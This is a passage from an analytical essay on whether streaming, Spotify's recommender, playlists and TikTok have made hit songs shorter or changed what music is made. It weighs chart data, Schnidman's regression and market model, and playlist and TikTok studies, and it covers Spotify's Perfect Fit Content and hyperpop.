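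The decline got steeper in the 2010s. Murrell, in *The age of average (encore)*, cites Billboard figures that put the average song on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart, at 4:10 in 2000. The journalist Chris Morris (2019) reported in *Songs Are Getting Shorter* that the average was 3:30 by the start of 2019, 20 seconds shorter than five years earlier. Together, these figures imply that songs lost about 20 seconds in the 14 years to 2014 and another 20 in the next five. The timing objection is therefore weaker for song length than for intros, because the fall in length began before streaming but sped up as streaming spread.

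The average top-10 hit then shortened abruptly, from 3:36 in 2018 to 3:10 in 2019, and stayed there into 2021 (Hit Songs Deconstructed, 2021). That one-year drop of 26 seconds is larger than the whole Hot 100's fall over the previous five years. "Old Town Road" by Lil Nas X, at 1:53, became the shortest US number one since 1965, as Trust (2019) noted in *Billboard Hot 100 Top 10s in 2019 Are, On Average, 30 Seconds Shorter*. Some of the drop in the average is probably chance, since the top 10 contains few songs and a handful of very short ones can move it.

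Hit songs became shorter in other countries too. The average length of a German top 10 song fell from 4:07 in 2000 to 3:05 in 2019, and the average length of a UK number one fell from 4:16 in 1998 to 3:03 in 2019, according to figures from the music company Ostereo reported by Big Issue (2019).

### Has the fall stopped?

In 2025, the last full chart year, songs in the UK Top 40 were longer than at any time since 2018, according to BBC News findings reported in MusicRadar's *I don't know if we're going to get back to Bohemian Rhapsody-length songs*. In the US, Hit Songs Deconstructed gives an average of 3:17 for that year's long-lasting top-10 hits and 3:29 for the others. The overall average is about 3:25, weighted by the number of songs in each group. However, Chien found that songs on Spotify's charts were still getting shorter in 2024.

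| Chart | Average in 2019 | Latest average |
|---|---|---|
| UK Top 40 | About 3:15 | Just under 3:30 (2025) |
| US top 10 | 3:10 | About 3:25 (2025) |
| Spotify charts | About 3:30 | About 3:00 (2024) |

Songs on the UK and US charts have regained about 15 seconds, while songs on the Spotify charts became 30 seconds shorter. The figures cover different years, which might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. US number ones averaged 3:34 in 2024, slightly more than the 3:27 that The Economist found for the first years of the decade, so they weren't getting shorter at the same time as songs on the Spotify charts. Chien's Spotify figures may also cover a different mix of countries and genres.

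The American rebound is less certain than the British one because the evidence for it covers fewer songs. om.co's *2020-to-2025* (2025) compares the US top 10 in one week of each year and finds almost no change, from 221.5 seconds to 219.2. The steep fall in song length of the late 2010s seems to have ended in the UK and US charts, and partly reversed.

Some long songs still become hits. Yungblud told the BBC that his nine-minute "Hello Heaven, Hello" was an attempt to "swim against the current". Sam Fender's "People Watching" lasts 5:11, and Lola Young's "Messy" lasts 4:44. "Messy" went viral on TikTok, the short-video app that many people blame for shorter songs. In 2025, "Steve's Lava Chicken", from *A Minecraft Movie*, became the shortest song ever to enter the Hot 100, at 34 seconds, which is just long enough to earn a royalty.

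### Chart rules, genres and songs that never chart

Chart compilers have changed what they count. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Hot 100*, Nielsen began tracking US sales for Billboard in 1991. Number ones started getting shorter the same year, so part of the decline in length might come from the new method picking up different songs.

Keden and Neuhaus explain that the German charts count a stream only if it comes from a paid subscription and lasts more than 30 seconds. When charts relied on sales, a purchase counted no matter how much of the song the buyer played. Now a play doesn't count if the listener leaves in the first half-minute, so songs with quick openings could do better even if no musician changed anything.

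The mix of genres on a chart also affects the average length. Suppose hip-hop songs run 30 seconds shorter than other songs, and their share of a chart rises from 20% to 40%. The average then falls by 6 seconds, even though neither kind of song has become shorter. But songs have become shorter within genres too. Chien reports that between 2018 and 2024 the average length fell by at least 17 seconds in each of the five most popular genres, and by 29 seconds in hip-hop and Latin music. *Pop songs are getting shorter in the era of streaming and TikTok* (*The Washington Post*, 2024) also reports a decline on the Hot 100 since 1990 regardless of genre. Hip-hop's growing share of the charts can't explain these declines, but its influence on other genres might. Charlie Harding, a music journalist whom Chien interviewed, points out that artists in other genres have borrowed hip-hop's song structures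 and vocal style.

The shift from hip-hop to pop would also explain only part of the recent rebound in song length. Pop overtook hip-hop in the US top 10 in 2025, rising from 29% of songs to 42%. Even if pop gained all 13 percentage points from hip-hop, and its songs were 30 seconds longer, the average would rise by only about 4 seconds, compared with the 15 seconds regained since 2019.

Finally, hits are a tiny fraction of released music. UCLA researchers analyzed 160,000 songs on Spotify, including many that were never hits. According to figures from that analysis published by Statista, songs released in 1990 averaged 4:19 and those released in 2020 averaged 3:17, close to the average for 1930. This suggests that the decline isn't only due to changes in which songs reach the charts. However, the analysis includes only songs that are on Spotify now, and an obscure single from 1990 is less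 likely to be there than one from 2020, so it is an incomplete record of what musicians made.

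## How much of the change in songs did recommendation cause?

Trends in song length can't show what recommendation did, because automated playlists, per-play payment and cheap home recording all spread in roughly the same years. The most direct attempt to isolate its effect is *Playing to the Algorithm*, by the economist Max Schnidman (2026). A simple regression in the paper links recommender systems to songs 24 seconds shorter. A full model of the market gives a headline figure of 8 seconds, and a fairer comparison using the same results reduces that to about 3.

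### What the regression can tell us

The regression covers 6,276 songs from Billboard's charts between 1940 and 2022. It explains a song's length using six indicator variables, one for each technology. An indicator is 0 for songs released before the technology arrived and 1 for every song released afterwards. Converted from minutes to seconds, the results are:

| Technology | Associated change in song length |
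|---|---|
| Vinyl | −21 seconds |
| Cassette | +49 seconds |
| CD | +53 seconds |
| Digital sales | −21 seconds |
| Streaming services (from 2011) | −12 seconds |
| Recommender systems (from 2015) | −24 seconds |

Schnidman describes the last two together as a 40-second fall, though they add up to 36.

The regression uses an indicator that switches on in 2015 and stays on, so it picks up everything that was different after 2015, including the sudden drop in the length of top-10 hits in 2019, whatever caused it. The regression has no variable for genre or for the gradual decline that began around 1990.

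Two of the other rows show that this method is weak evidence about causes. Digital sales are associated with a fall of 21 seconds, almost as large as the one for recommender systems. But Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, earned its money per sale and showed people bestseller lists instead of personal recommendations. Vinyl also has a negative figure, even though an LP held far more music than earlier discs.

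Schnidman also tested whether the trend in song length changed in 2011 and in 2015, and found a clear break at both dates. These breaks add little evidence, because hit songs got longer for decades and then shorter. A single straight line fits that pattern badly, so splitting the line at almost any date in the period of decline would probably improve the fit.

*Music Ex Machina*, Schnidman's 2025 doctoral dissertation on the same material, said that streaming and recommender systems had "led to" the 40-second fall. The 2026 paper correctly calls the relationship a correlation and states that the regression doesn't establish a cause.

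### Listeners, Spotify and labels

To study causes, Schnidman built a model of how songs reach the market. The model uses a dataset of about 160 million Spotify listening sessions from July to September 2018. The dataset includes each song's length, tempo and other audio features, roughly how long the listener played it, and whether it came from an algorithmic playlist, a human-edited one, or the listener's own search or collection. The songs are anonymous, but Schnidman identified about 130,000 of them by matching their audio features to those of songs on Spotify's charts. The estimates use a sample of 100,000 sessions, with about 2 million plays. A second dataset covers the 9,245 songs that entered Spotify's US top 200 between 2017 and 2021.

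The model has three kinds of agent. Listeners receive one song at a time and either listen for at least 30 seconds, skip it or log off. The recommender gives each song a probability φ of reaching a listener. Labels and other rightsholders decide whether to release each song. A label can reach a listener through the recommender or without it:

*chance of a listen = φ × (chance if recommended) + (1 − φ) × (chance if found directly)*

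These chances determine the song's share of all listening, and so its revenue. The label then applies an entry rule:

*release the song if expected revenue over three years ≥ fixed cost*

The fixed cost covers writing, producing and releasing the song. Labels forecast revenue by looking at the average song on the chart and ignore what any particular rival does. Economists call this an oblivious equilibrium, and it makes it possible to compute a market with thousands of songs.

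In the model, a change in recommendation changes the mix of songs by changing which ones labels expect to be profitable. For example, a label releases a song that costs $1.9 million if it expects the song to earn $2.2 million, but not if a different recommender would cut the expected revenue to $1.8 million.

Labels don't publish what individual songs cost, so Schnidman estimated costs from revenue and the companies' profit margins. Universal's margin is 16.5%, so a Universal song with an expected revenue of $2 million is estimated to cost $1.67 million. The median estimated cost of a song that reaches the top 200 is $1.9 million. For comparison, Schnidman cites a report that Rihanna's "Man Down" cost about $1.2 million in 2011, including $1 million for marketing.

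### Inferring what Spotify's recommender favours

The data don't record which songs Spotify's software evaluated but didn't recommend. Schnidman instead estimated how a song's features affect the chance that a listener finishes it, and used that chance as φ. This choice is based on a 2023 account by Howie Singer and Bill Rosenblatt, who report that Spotify's recommender favors songs that people play to the end.

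Of all the musical features in this equation, length has the largest effect. Making a song one standard deviation (68 seconds) longer lowers the odds that a listener finishes it by about 17% (an odds ratio of 0.826). Cutting 30 seconds from an average song would raise φ, the probability that a listener finishes it, from about 28% to about 30% in the model. So even if the equation describes Spotify correctly, the reward for a shorter song is modest.

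But people would finish long songs less often even if no recommender existed. Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of skipping any song in any given minute. They will finish 51% of three-minute songs but only 41% of four-minute songs, because the longer songs give them more time to skip. The equation would then show a "preference" for short songs that comes entirely from this extra time. Spotify's software does favour short songs if it ranks them by raw completion, but it may not if its engineers adjust for length. This estimate would be the same in both cases.

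The equation's pseudo-R² is 0.008, so the listed features barely improve on guessing the average completion rate for every song. Because the equation predicts what listeners did, the low figure mainly shows that tempo, length and the other features barely help predict whether someone will finish a song. Schnidman instead takes it as a sign that Spotify relies on information missing from the data, such as what similar listeners play, which may be true.

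The dataset would support a more direct test. It shows which plays came from algorithmic playlists and radio stations, so a researcher could check whether those songs are shorter than the ones people chose for themselves.

These algorithmic sources supplied about 14% of plays. The model treats 1 − φ as the chance of finding a song directly, so an average φ of 28% gives recommendation about twice the weight it has in the data. The model also assumes that nobody finds a song without the recommender in its first 14 days, although some fans search for a star's new single on the day it comes out. Both choices probably exaggerate how much labels depend on the recommender.

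### Do listeners want longer songs?

Schnidman argues that the recommender favours shorter songs while "consumers are likelier to listen to longer songs". The paper's own estimates don't really support this contrast. For a song one standard deviation longer than average, the odds that someone listens for at least 30 seconds are 1.6% lower when they chose the song themselves and 3.0% lower when Spotify recommended it, so listeners also slightly favour shorter songs.

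A weaker version of the claim holds up better. The equations give an ideal length of just under four minutes for music people choose themselves and about 3:16 for recommended music. Songs on the chart average 3:23. But moving from the chart average to the ideal would raise the odds of a listen by less than 1%.

The apparent conflict may arise because the listener equation measures whether someone reached 30 seconds, while the recommender equation measures whether they reached the end. The listener in the example above, with a 20% chance of skipping each minute, is as likely to reach 30 seconds of a four-minute song as of a three-minute song, but less likely to finish it. The same taste would therefore look like indifference to length in one equation and aversion to it in the other.

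### Two other ways to recommend songs

Schnidman then used the model to estimate which songs would still make money if Spotify recommended music differently. The analysis covers 749 songs released in the first nine months of 2018 that reached the top 200.

In the first scenario, which represents having no recommender, recommendations are random and every song has a 25% chance of reaching a listener. In the second, the chance depends on the song's popularity and not on personal data. Schnidman compares this to the iTunes bestseller lists, or to a ban on personalised recommendations.

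| | Random | By popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Songs that make money | 501 | 297 |
| Songs that lose money | 248 | 452 |
| Average length, songs that make money | 210 seconds | 209 seconds |
| Average length, songs that lose money | 202 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Average tempo, songs that make money | 140 beats per minute | 153 beats per minute |
| Average tempo, songs that lose money | 94 beats per minute | 107 beats per minute |
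| Change in listener welfare | About −2% | About −5% |

With random recommendations, the average length of songs on the market would rise by about 3 seconds, from 207.2 seconds for all 749 songs to 209.9 for the 501 that stay. The paper's abstract states that songs "would be 8 seconds longer on average", but that figure compares the songs that stay with the songs that go, rather than with all the songs there were before.

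Even the 8-second gap in average length is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5% level, but given the standard errors, it could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 seconds. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of lengths in the two groups, found no significant difference (p = 0.21).

According to the paper's introduction, songs would be 3 seconds shorter in the popularity scenario, but in its results the songs that make money are 3 seconds longer than those that don't. The discrepancy seems to come from subtracting in the other order. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the songs that make money average less than 2 seconds longer than all 749 songs.

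Schnidman also concludes that recommender systems have reduced the variety of music, but the results don't show this for song length. The standard errors imply that lengths have a standard deviation of about 48 seconds both among songs that make money under random recommendations and among those that don't. Removing the second group would therefore leave song lengths about as varied as before.

### Songs that were losing money anyway

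A more serious problem is that some of the 248 songs lose money in the model before anything changes. Schnidman acknowledges this but doesn't report how many.

Schnidman's model uses two different costs for each song. It first sets the cost at roughly 80% of the song's own expected revenue, so every song makes a profit. The simulations then replace this figure with the median cost for songs with similar features. As a result, a song that earns much less than similar songs seems too expensive to release, even under Spotify's existing recommender.

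The published estimates allow a rough calculation of how often this occurs. At a 20% profit margin, a song on an independent label with average features loses money if its cost is less than 80% of the median. About 30% of such songs meet that condition in the cost distribution that Schnidman estimated. Under random recommendations, 33% of songs lose money. The true starting figure could be higher or lower, because the spread of costs varies with the song and the label, but most of the 248 songs may already have been losing money.

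The results for tempo support the same conclusion. Songs that make money are about 47 beats per minute faster than songs that don't, a large gap given that the standard deviation of tempo on the chart is 30. The gap is almost identical in the two scenarios, so the change in recommendation probably didn't cause it. A more likely explanation is that the model predicts more revenue for fast songs but has no term for tempo in its cost equation. Slow songs would then have the same predicted costs as fast ones but lower revenue, and would lose money under any recommender. If so, the results don't support Schnidman's conclusion that Spotify's recommender brought slower songs to market.

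The random scenario also lowers the average song's chance of recommendation, from about 28% to 25%. Some songs may lose money because of this drop rather than because the recommendations are random. A cleaner test would hold the average chance fixed and count only the songs that switch from profit to loss.

### Are listeners better off?

Schnidman finds that listeners benefit from personalised recommendations, because more songs are worth releasing. Welfare is about 2% lower with random recommendations and about 5% lower with recommendations by popularity.

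Removing a song always lowers welfare under this formula, which gives each song a score for its appeal, adds up the exponentials of the scores and takes the logarithm of the total. If all 749 songs are equally appealing and each has a score of 0, welfare is log 749, or 6.62. If only 501 remain, it is log 501, or 6.22, which is 6% lower. The loss is the same even if the 248 missing songs were near-copies of the others and nobody would notice they were gone.

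None of the scenarios can add a song, because the data contain only songs that were released and reached the chart. A long song that a label turned down in 2018, but would have released under a different recommender, can't appear in any of them. The welfare formula also leaves out φ, so it doesn't account for whether people find the songs they would like, even though helping them do so is a recommender's main purpose.

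On the other hand, losing songs might harm listeners more than the model suggests. In Schnidman's model, labels can forecast a song's revenue from its features. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), whose model Schnidman builds on, found that tripling the number of songs benefits listeners almost 20 times as much when labels predict quality imperfectly as when they predict it perfectly, because some songs that looked unpromising turn out to be hits. The 2% and 5% figures are therefore weak evidence about the size of the benefit. They aren't strong evidence about its direction either, since the formula can only show a loss when songs disappear.

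### Earlier versions of the estimate

The main estimate has changed a good deal between versions of the paper. An October draft (Schnidman, 2024) reported a gap of 8 seconds. A month later, *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2024) put it at 33 seconds. The abstract still gave that figure in August 2025 (Schnidman, 2025), but the 2026 version returned to 8 seconds.

| | October 2024 | November 2024 | May 2026 |
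|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in the exercise | 1,232 | 1,053 | 749 |
| Chance of recommendation in the random scenario | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of songs that lose money | 64% | 26% | 33% |
| Gap between songs that stay and songs that go | 8 seconds | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Rise compared with all songs | 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Typical fixed cost | $80,000 | $170,000 | $1.9 million |

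The row for the rise compared with all songs applies the same correction to each version. Its estimates range from 3 to 9 seconds, which is less variation than in the headline figure, and the direction is always the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the versions share most of their assumptions and so could share the same errors.

Other results changed more between the November 2024 and 2026 versions. The gap in tempo rose from under 2 beats per minute to 47, and the estimated cost of a song rose elevenfold. Schnidman checked both cost estimates against the same report on "Man Down", using the $78,000 spent on production for the first and the $1.2 million total for the second, so the comparison does little to support either.

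### Songwriters can't respond in the model

In the paper's model, a label receives a finished song and decides whether to release it. Nobody can cut the intro or drop a verse. The 3-second estimate therefore includes only the effect of songs entering and exiting the market, not of creators adapting their songs. The paper's conclusion describes the results as a "strategic response by producers", but producers in the model can respond only by holding a song back.

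Adaptation could be larger. Schnidman writes that music executives have confirmed releasing shorter and more danceable songs to suit the recommender. But in The Music Network's *Is streaming making songs shorter in Aus, or just the USA?*, Jaime Gough, who ran an independent Australian publisher, said he had neither heard of nor noticed songs getting shorter because of streaming. A publisher might miss a change of a few seconds a year, and an executive might overstate how deliberate a change was, so neither account is enough to determine the size of the effect.

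If the 3-second estimate is right, entry and exit account for about an eighth of the 24 seconds that the regression links to recommender systems. Adaptation could explain some of the remaining 21 seconds, but so could payment rules, changes in genre and anything else that happened after 2015.

### Separating recommendation from payment

The dates in the regression might help separate the effect of payment from that of recommendation. Spotify brought payment by the play to the United States in 2011 and introduced its recommender in 2015, so perhaps payment explains the 12 seconds and recommendation explains the 24.

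But payment per play mattered little to labels until streaming brought in much of their income. By 2018, services such as Spotify and Apple Music accounted for 75% of the industry's revenue, according to Morris (2019), who attributes shorter songs to the payment rule alone. A label had much more reason to worry about plays per hour in 2016 than in 2011. The effect of payment would therefore have grown through the 2010s, and much of it would appear in the regression as an effect of recommender systems.

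Schnidman's model doesn't separate the effects of recommendation and payment either. Both of its scenarios change the recommender but keep the payment rule the same. The payment rule favours shorter songs mainly because more of them fit into an hour, but listeners in the model also hear the same number of songs however long each one lasts. Even if the model had found no effect of recommendation, payment might still have shortened songs considerably.

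Spotify itself may even benefit from longer songs. Its 2011 contract guaranteed Sony at least 2.25 cents for each play by a listener on the free, advertising-supported tier. Where that minimum applied, an hour of three-minute songs cost Spotify 45 cents and an hour of four-minute songs about 34. As Schnidman points out, this gave the company a reason to prefer longer songs. The current terms are secret, so it isn't clear whether that reason still exists.

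### Separating recommendation from genre and taste

The timing of changes in hip-hop song length doesn't fit a steady effect of recommendation. The Music Network, using Billboard's figures, reports that hip-hop songs in the US top 10 got 38 seconds longer between 2015 and 2017, just after Spotify introduced its recommender. They then got 12 seconds shorter in 2018 and another 51 seconds shorter in 2019, when they averaged 2:48. The share of all top-10 hits under three minutes rose from 4% in 2016 to 12% in 2018 and 39% in 2019.

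Some of this movement is probably chance. Recommendation could also have had a delayed effect if musicians needed a few years to learn what it rewarded. But a change this abrupt looks more like a fashion, with artists copying a few very short hits. Chien thinks home recording, which is unrelated to ranking, also contributed to songs designed to catch the ear in the first few seconds. It let musicians write and produce a song at the same time, when previously they had to write it first because studio time was expensive.

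Schnidman's model includes audio features such as tempo, danceability and the amount of speech, but not genre. These features can capture part of the difference between rap and rock, but they can't show whether a label released more short songs because of the recommender or because it had signed more rappers.

Schnidman tested for a change in taste using Spotify's charts from 2017 to 2021. In the first test, longer songs gained about 3% in streams relative to shorter ones over the five years. In the second, which tracked which of the weekly top 50 songs people chose, choices also shifted towards longer songs. Schnidman considers both shifts too small to matter.

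In the second test, the size of the change in taste depends on how long a period is. Taste starts at −0.487, meaning a preference for shorter songs, and rises by 0.003 per period. The data cover 207 weeks, so if a period is a week, the total rise is about 0.6, which would be enough to reverse the original preference. Whatever the length of a period, taste moves towards longer songs, so these tests give no sign that changing taste made songs shorter in those years. They don't cover the long decline before 2017, and they measure taste by counting streams, some of which came from recommendations.

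### Other causal studies

Most causal research on music platforms has measured what people listen to rather than what musicians make. When Universal Music Group withdrew its songs from TikTok during a licensing dispute, *The Value of Silence* compared them with songs from Sony and Warner, which stayed. Overall demand for Universal's music on services such as Spotify and YouTube didn't change significantly. Plays of the songs that had been on TikTok rose 2% to 3% after their removal, which suggests that some people had been listening to them on TikTok instead. This design is stronger than Schnidman's because a real event changed what the platform offered and there was a comparison group, but the study covers only songs that already existed, so it doesn't show whether musicians changed what they made.

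The closest supply-side comparison is an older study, Benner and Waldfogel (2016). According to Schnidman's summary, it compared how different kinds of label changed what they released after music went digital. It found that major labels put out fewer albums and relied more on artists who had already succeeded, while independent labels put out more. This is good evidence that a new technology can change which music reaches the market. The effect can also run in opposite directions for different labels, which an average song length would hide.

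## Have playlists and short video changed which kinds of music get made?

Streaming might have changed song length, and playlists and short videos could also affect which kinds of music people make. For example, playlists could reward quiet piano pieces for studying, and short videos could reward songs with a chorus that suits a 20-second clip. The strength of that pressure depends on how much a musician gains from being included in a playlist or video.

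### What a place on a playlist is worth

Editors choose songs they expect to do well, so the songs on a big playlist would probably have had more plays than others anyway. To isolate the playlist's effect, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, looked for sudden changes in streams when songs joined or left Today's Top Hits. Spotify's staff edit this list, which had 18.5 million followers in December 2017. A song's popularity usually changes gradually, so an abrupt change at those moments probably comes from the list. When the editors added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" in October 2017, its daily US streams rose by roughly 100,000. They fell by about the same amount when the editors removed the song four weeks later.

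Averaging the gains from joining and the losses from leaving, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the list added about 260,000 streams a day worldwide. Songs stayed for 74.4 days on average and a few joined more than once, so the total is:

*259,531 streams a day × 74.4 days × 1.004 stays per song ≈ 19.4 million streams*

Spotify paid rightsholders $6 to $8.40 per thousand streams, so a place on the playlist was worth between $116,000 and $163,000. Being on it didn't seem to raise a song's iTunes sales.

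The Global Top 50 allowed a different test, because it lists the most-streamed songs from a day or two earlier. Streams usually fall by just under 2% from one rank to the next, but they fell by 6% between the 50th song and the 51st. No editor chose which songs made the list, so the extra drop is good evidence that the list itself attracts plays. A typical stay on the list added about 3 million streams.

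A much larger study found a seemingly much smaller effect. In *Driving Music Demand in the Age of Streaming*, Wlömert, Papies and van Heerde (2025) examined 200,455 cases in which a song was added to a playlist and later removed, and compared each song with a similar one. Streams rose by 8.5% on average while the song was on the playlist, and stayed 4% higher afterwards.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the playlists. Today's Top Hits had more followers than any other list on Spotify, while the newer study covers 23,721 playlists, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand*. Songs on the most-followed fifth of those playlists gained 21.6%, and songs on the least-followed fifth gained nothing. The 19.4 million streams from Today's Top Hits are almost a quarter of the average total for songs on that list. The two percentages have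 different bases, but they suggest that big playlists raise streams by broadly similar proportions in both studies. The money differs because hits get so many more streams. In the newer study's simulations, a place on a playlist in the top fifth earns about $2,000 over 90 days.

The newer study also covers only songs added to a single playlist. Other playlists often add a song around the same time as Today's Top Hits, so Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimate may include some of those playlists' effect.

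Whether $116,000 would change anyone's plans depends on what a hit costs to make. The latest version of Schnidman's paper gives a median cost of $1.9 million for a song in Spotify's US top 200, and $116,000 is about 6% of that. The November 2024 version gave $170,000, which would make it about two-thirds. For musicians with small budgets, a place on a much smaller list could matter more. Songs that had appeared on few playlists gained 14.6% from a new one, compared with 3.4% for those with the most exposure.

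*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) estimated the combined effect of the 3,267 most-followed playlists for new music. Every thousand followers added 6.6 streams a day, compared with about 14 for Today's Top Hits, based on the earlier study's figures. These playlists accounted for 16% of streams of top-200 songs at the start of 2020, up from 12% in 2017.

Spotify can change how much a song gains from a playlist by redesigning its app, even if the playlist stays the same. In *The Sound of Salience*, Rackowitz and Haampland (2025) studied a redesign that made the Top 50 lists less prominent and made them compete with more personalised playlists. The gain from entering the Global Top 50 fell from 5.2% to 2.1%, according to idw's *How platform design steers demand* (2025), and listening spread to a broader range of songs.

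All these estimates concern playlists that are the same for every listener, at least within a country. Editors choose the songs for most of the big ones, and the Top 50 lists are based on stream counts. Spotify's Discover Weekly is personalised. The $116,000 figure measures what an editor's decision can be worth, and the reward for suiting the personalised system could be larger or smaller. Editors' choices are also easier to imitate, since any musician can listen to Today's Top Hits.

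### When Universal left TikTok

Short video gives musicians a chance to reach listeners with part of a song. TikTok recommends that videos last 21 to 34 seconds, and most contain music, often a song's chorus or hook. Universal withdrew its songs from TikTok in February 2024 in a licensing dispute that was partly about the value of this exposure. Universal argued that people who heard its music on TikTok would stream it less elsewhere, while TikTok argued that the exposure was good promotion. The songs returned in May.

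Researchers compared Universal's songs with those of other labels to find out who was right, and reached opposite answers:

| Study | Songs | What it averages | Effect of removal on streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Value of Silence* | Previously on TikTok | Percentage changes | +2% to +3% |
| *The Impact of Social Media on Music Demand* (2024) | US and German samples | Percentage changes | +2% to +3% |
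| Bairathi, Lambrecht and Rao, in *Social Media, Music Consumption, and Cross-Platform Spillover Effects* | Previously on TikTok | Numbers of streams | −2.2% |

An increase in streaming after music is removed from TikTok suggests that TikTok had been taking listeners away from streaming services, and a decrease suggests that it had been sending them there.

*The Impact of Social Media on Music Demand* (2024) was an early draft by Winkler, Hotz-Behofsits and colleagues, who have since changed their conclusion. In the 2026 version, *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?*, they used one dataset of 53,753 Universal songs and estimated that streams rose by 0.6% when every song's percentage change had equal weight, but that total streams fell by about 3%.

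The average percentage change in streams per song can be positive even when total streams fall. Suppose nine little-known songs have 1,000 streams a week each and one viral hit has 100,000. After all ten leave TikTok, each little-known song gains 1% and the hit loses 5%. The average change per song is a 0.4% gain, but total streams fall by 4.5%.

The real data are about as lopsided. The 10% of songs that appeared in the most TikTok videos accounted for 96% of the videos, and the most-streamed 10% accounted for 76% of Spotify streams. Using the methods that track total streams, Winkler and colleagues found losses of about 5% among the most viral 10% and almost no change among the rest.

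This explains much of the disagreement, but not all. *The Value of Silence* uses several methods, including one based on the number of streams, and still finds gains for songs that had been on TikTok. It also argues that TikTok wouldn't have agreed to pay Universal more in May if its videos were helping Universal's streams. That argument is weak, because TikTok needed the music for its own videos and might have paid more for that reason alone.

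The comparison may also overstate how many listeners Universal's songs lost, because when they disappeared, some people making videos used other labels' songs instead, and those songs may have gained listeners as a result. Winkler and colleagues therefore looked at TikTok's 2025 outage in the United States, which affected every label at once, and again found that streaming fell. On balance, the evidence suggests that TikTok promotes the songs that go viral on it and does little for the typical song.

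The gain is modest for songs that are already well known. The most viral tenth of songs each lost about 44,000 streams a week, worth roughly $260 at $6 per thousand streams. The Universal songs in this dataset were about 18 years old on average, so the figure mostly reflects songs people had known for years. A new song by an unknown singer could gain far more.

Two other results suggest that TikTok helps people discover music. Bairathi and colleagues found that people identified Universal's songs 10.6% less often on Shazam, an app that names a song from a recording of it. *The Value of Silence* reports that Universal songs that had never been on TikTok lost 1% to 3% of their streams, mainly those by artists who had other songs there. An artist might therefore write one song with a hook for TikTok and not adapt the rest of the album, since people who discover that song may go on to hear the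 others.

None of these studies examines whether artists actually do this.

### Music for studying and sleeping

The clearest cases of people making music for playlists involve background music. Either a musician writes a track for a playlist, hoping its editors will accept it (targeting), or a company pays for tracks to supply the playlist (commissioning).

Musicians have some reason to target playlists for particular activities. Wlömert and colleagues found that playlists for activities such as studying or running raised streams more than playlists based on a genre or artist, perhaps because people return to them and leave them on for longer. Songs also gained more while on a playlist if they fitted in with the other songs on it. Songs that had most often appeared with those other songs on different playlists gained 12.4%, compared with 3.9% for songs that had done so least. A close match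 in musical style also helped, but by less. Songs that fitted poorly kept more of their gains after leaving the playlist, so a musician who wants lasting fans has some reason to stand out.

Commissioning is better documented, largely because of the journalist Liz Pelly. In *Harper's Magazine* in December 2024, she reported that Spotify had run a programme called Perfect Fit Content since 2017. According to a summary of her article in MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, stock music companies supplied tracks for playlists such as Deep Focus, Cocktail Jazz and Bossa Nova Dinner, often under invented artist names. Spotify paid lower royalties on these tracks, and Pelly reported that the company pressed its editors to use more of them. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) says the practice was most common in lo-fi hip-hop,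 jazz, ambient and classical playlists. Deep Focus had more than 4.5 million subscribers. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* had reported in 2022 that about 20 songwriters were behind more than 500 artist names.

Pelly also interviewed a jazz musician who recorded for one of these suppliers. The musician listened to earlier Perfect Fit Content playlists for reference, wrote similar pieces, then recorded several in one session with a small group. This is more direct evidence than any chart trend that playlists affect what musicians make, because it shows someone composing to match a playlist.

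Spotify disputes the broader account. It told MIDiA Research that its editors choose what "positively resonates with our users", that there is demand for mood and background music, and that none of its agreements promise a place on a playlist. It also said that listening to these suppliers' music "has remained consistent, and low, over the past decade". In an earlier statement reported by Resident Advisor, Spotify said, "We do not and have never created 'fake' artists".

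Much of Spotify's statement is compatible with Pelly's account. Outside companies can supply music under invented names without Spotify creating the artists itself. A supplier can also have a small share of all listening on Spotify but a large share of one jazz playlist. The two accounts directly conflict on why editors chose the tracks, and Spotify's statement includes no listening figures that would help settle this.

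Even if Pelly is right on every point, payment and human decisions are the main causes. Spotify's recommender may have helped people find the playlists, but the reported pressure on editors came from managers who wanted cheaper music. Commissioning music is also not new. MIDiA Research points out that songwriters in New York's Tin Pan Alley sold their work to publishers for a flat fee, and publishers often urged them to write in whatever style was selling best.

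The playlists may also have changed which music people hear without changing what musicians record. In 2017, the music writer David Turner found that stock music had replaced music by artists such as Brian Eno and Jon Hopkins on Spotify's Ambient Chill playlist. Eno's own recordings stayed the same. The change was selection if the stock tracks already existed, and entry if the supplier made them because the playlist offered an audience.

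### How hyperpop got a playlist

A playlist can also affect a style that already exists. Musicians were making hyperpop, a style of electronic pop with exaggerated, heavily processed sounds, before Spotify gave it a playlist, and nobody at Spotify had commissioned it. Glenn McDonald, an engineer at Spotify, sorted music from about a million artists into more than 6,000 named genres, and added "hyperpop" to the list in 2018. The following year Spotify launched a playlist with that name, edited by Lizzy Szabo. The duo 100 gecs and others from the scene later chose songs for it as guests.

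The playlist helped the style reach a wider audience. McDonald's genre data came partly from an algorithm, and editors then chose the songs. The immediate effect was to label and promote music that already existed.

Labelling could still affect what musicians make later. Once a style has a name and a prominent list of examples, newcomers can copy it and pitch their songs to the playlist's editor. Artists whose music only partly fits may move towards the centre of the style or start to avoid it. Researchers could check this by comparing how varied the scene's songs were before and after 2019, separately for newcomers and artists who were already active. Growth in the playlist's audience doesn't by itself show that either group changed its sound.

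### Has music become more uniform?

The best-known test of whether songs grow more alike as musicians copy what succeeds on playlists found that they became more varied. Bourreau, Moreau and Wikström (2022), in *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?*, analysed weekly charts from ten countries between 1990 and 2015. They measured how much the charting songs varied in ten features, including tempo, loudness, danceability and length, according to an earlier version of the paper. Variety fell during the periods they associate with iTunes and YouTube, then rose significantly once Spotify and similar services arrived.

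This counts against the claim that streaming made hits uniform from the start. But the data end in 2015, the year Schnidman gives for the arrival of Spotify's recommender, so they can't show what happened as personalised recommendation spread. The researchers also divided history into periods, so other changes at the same time could have contributed to the result.
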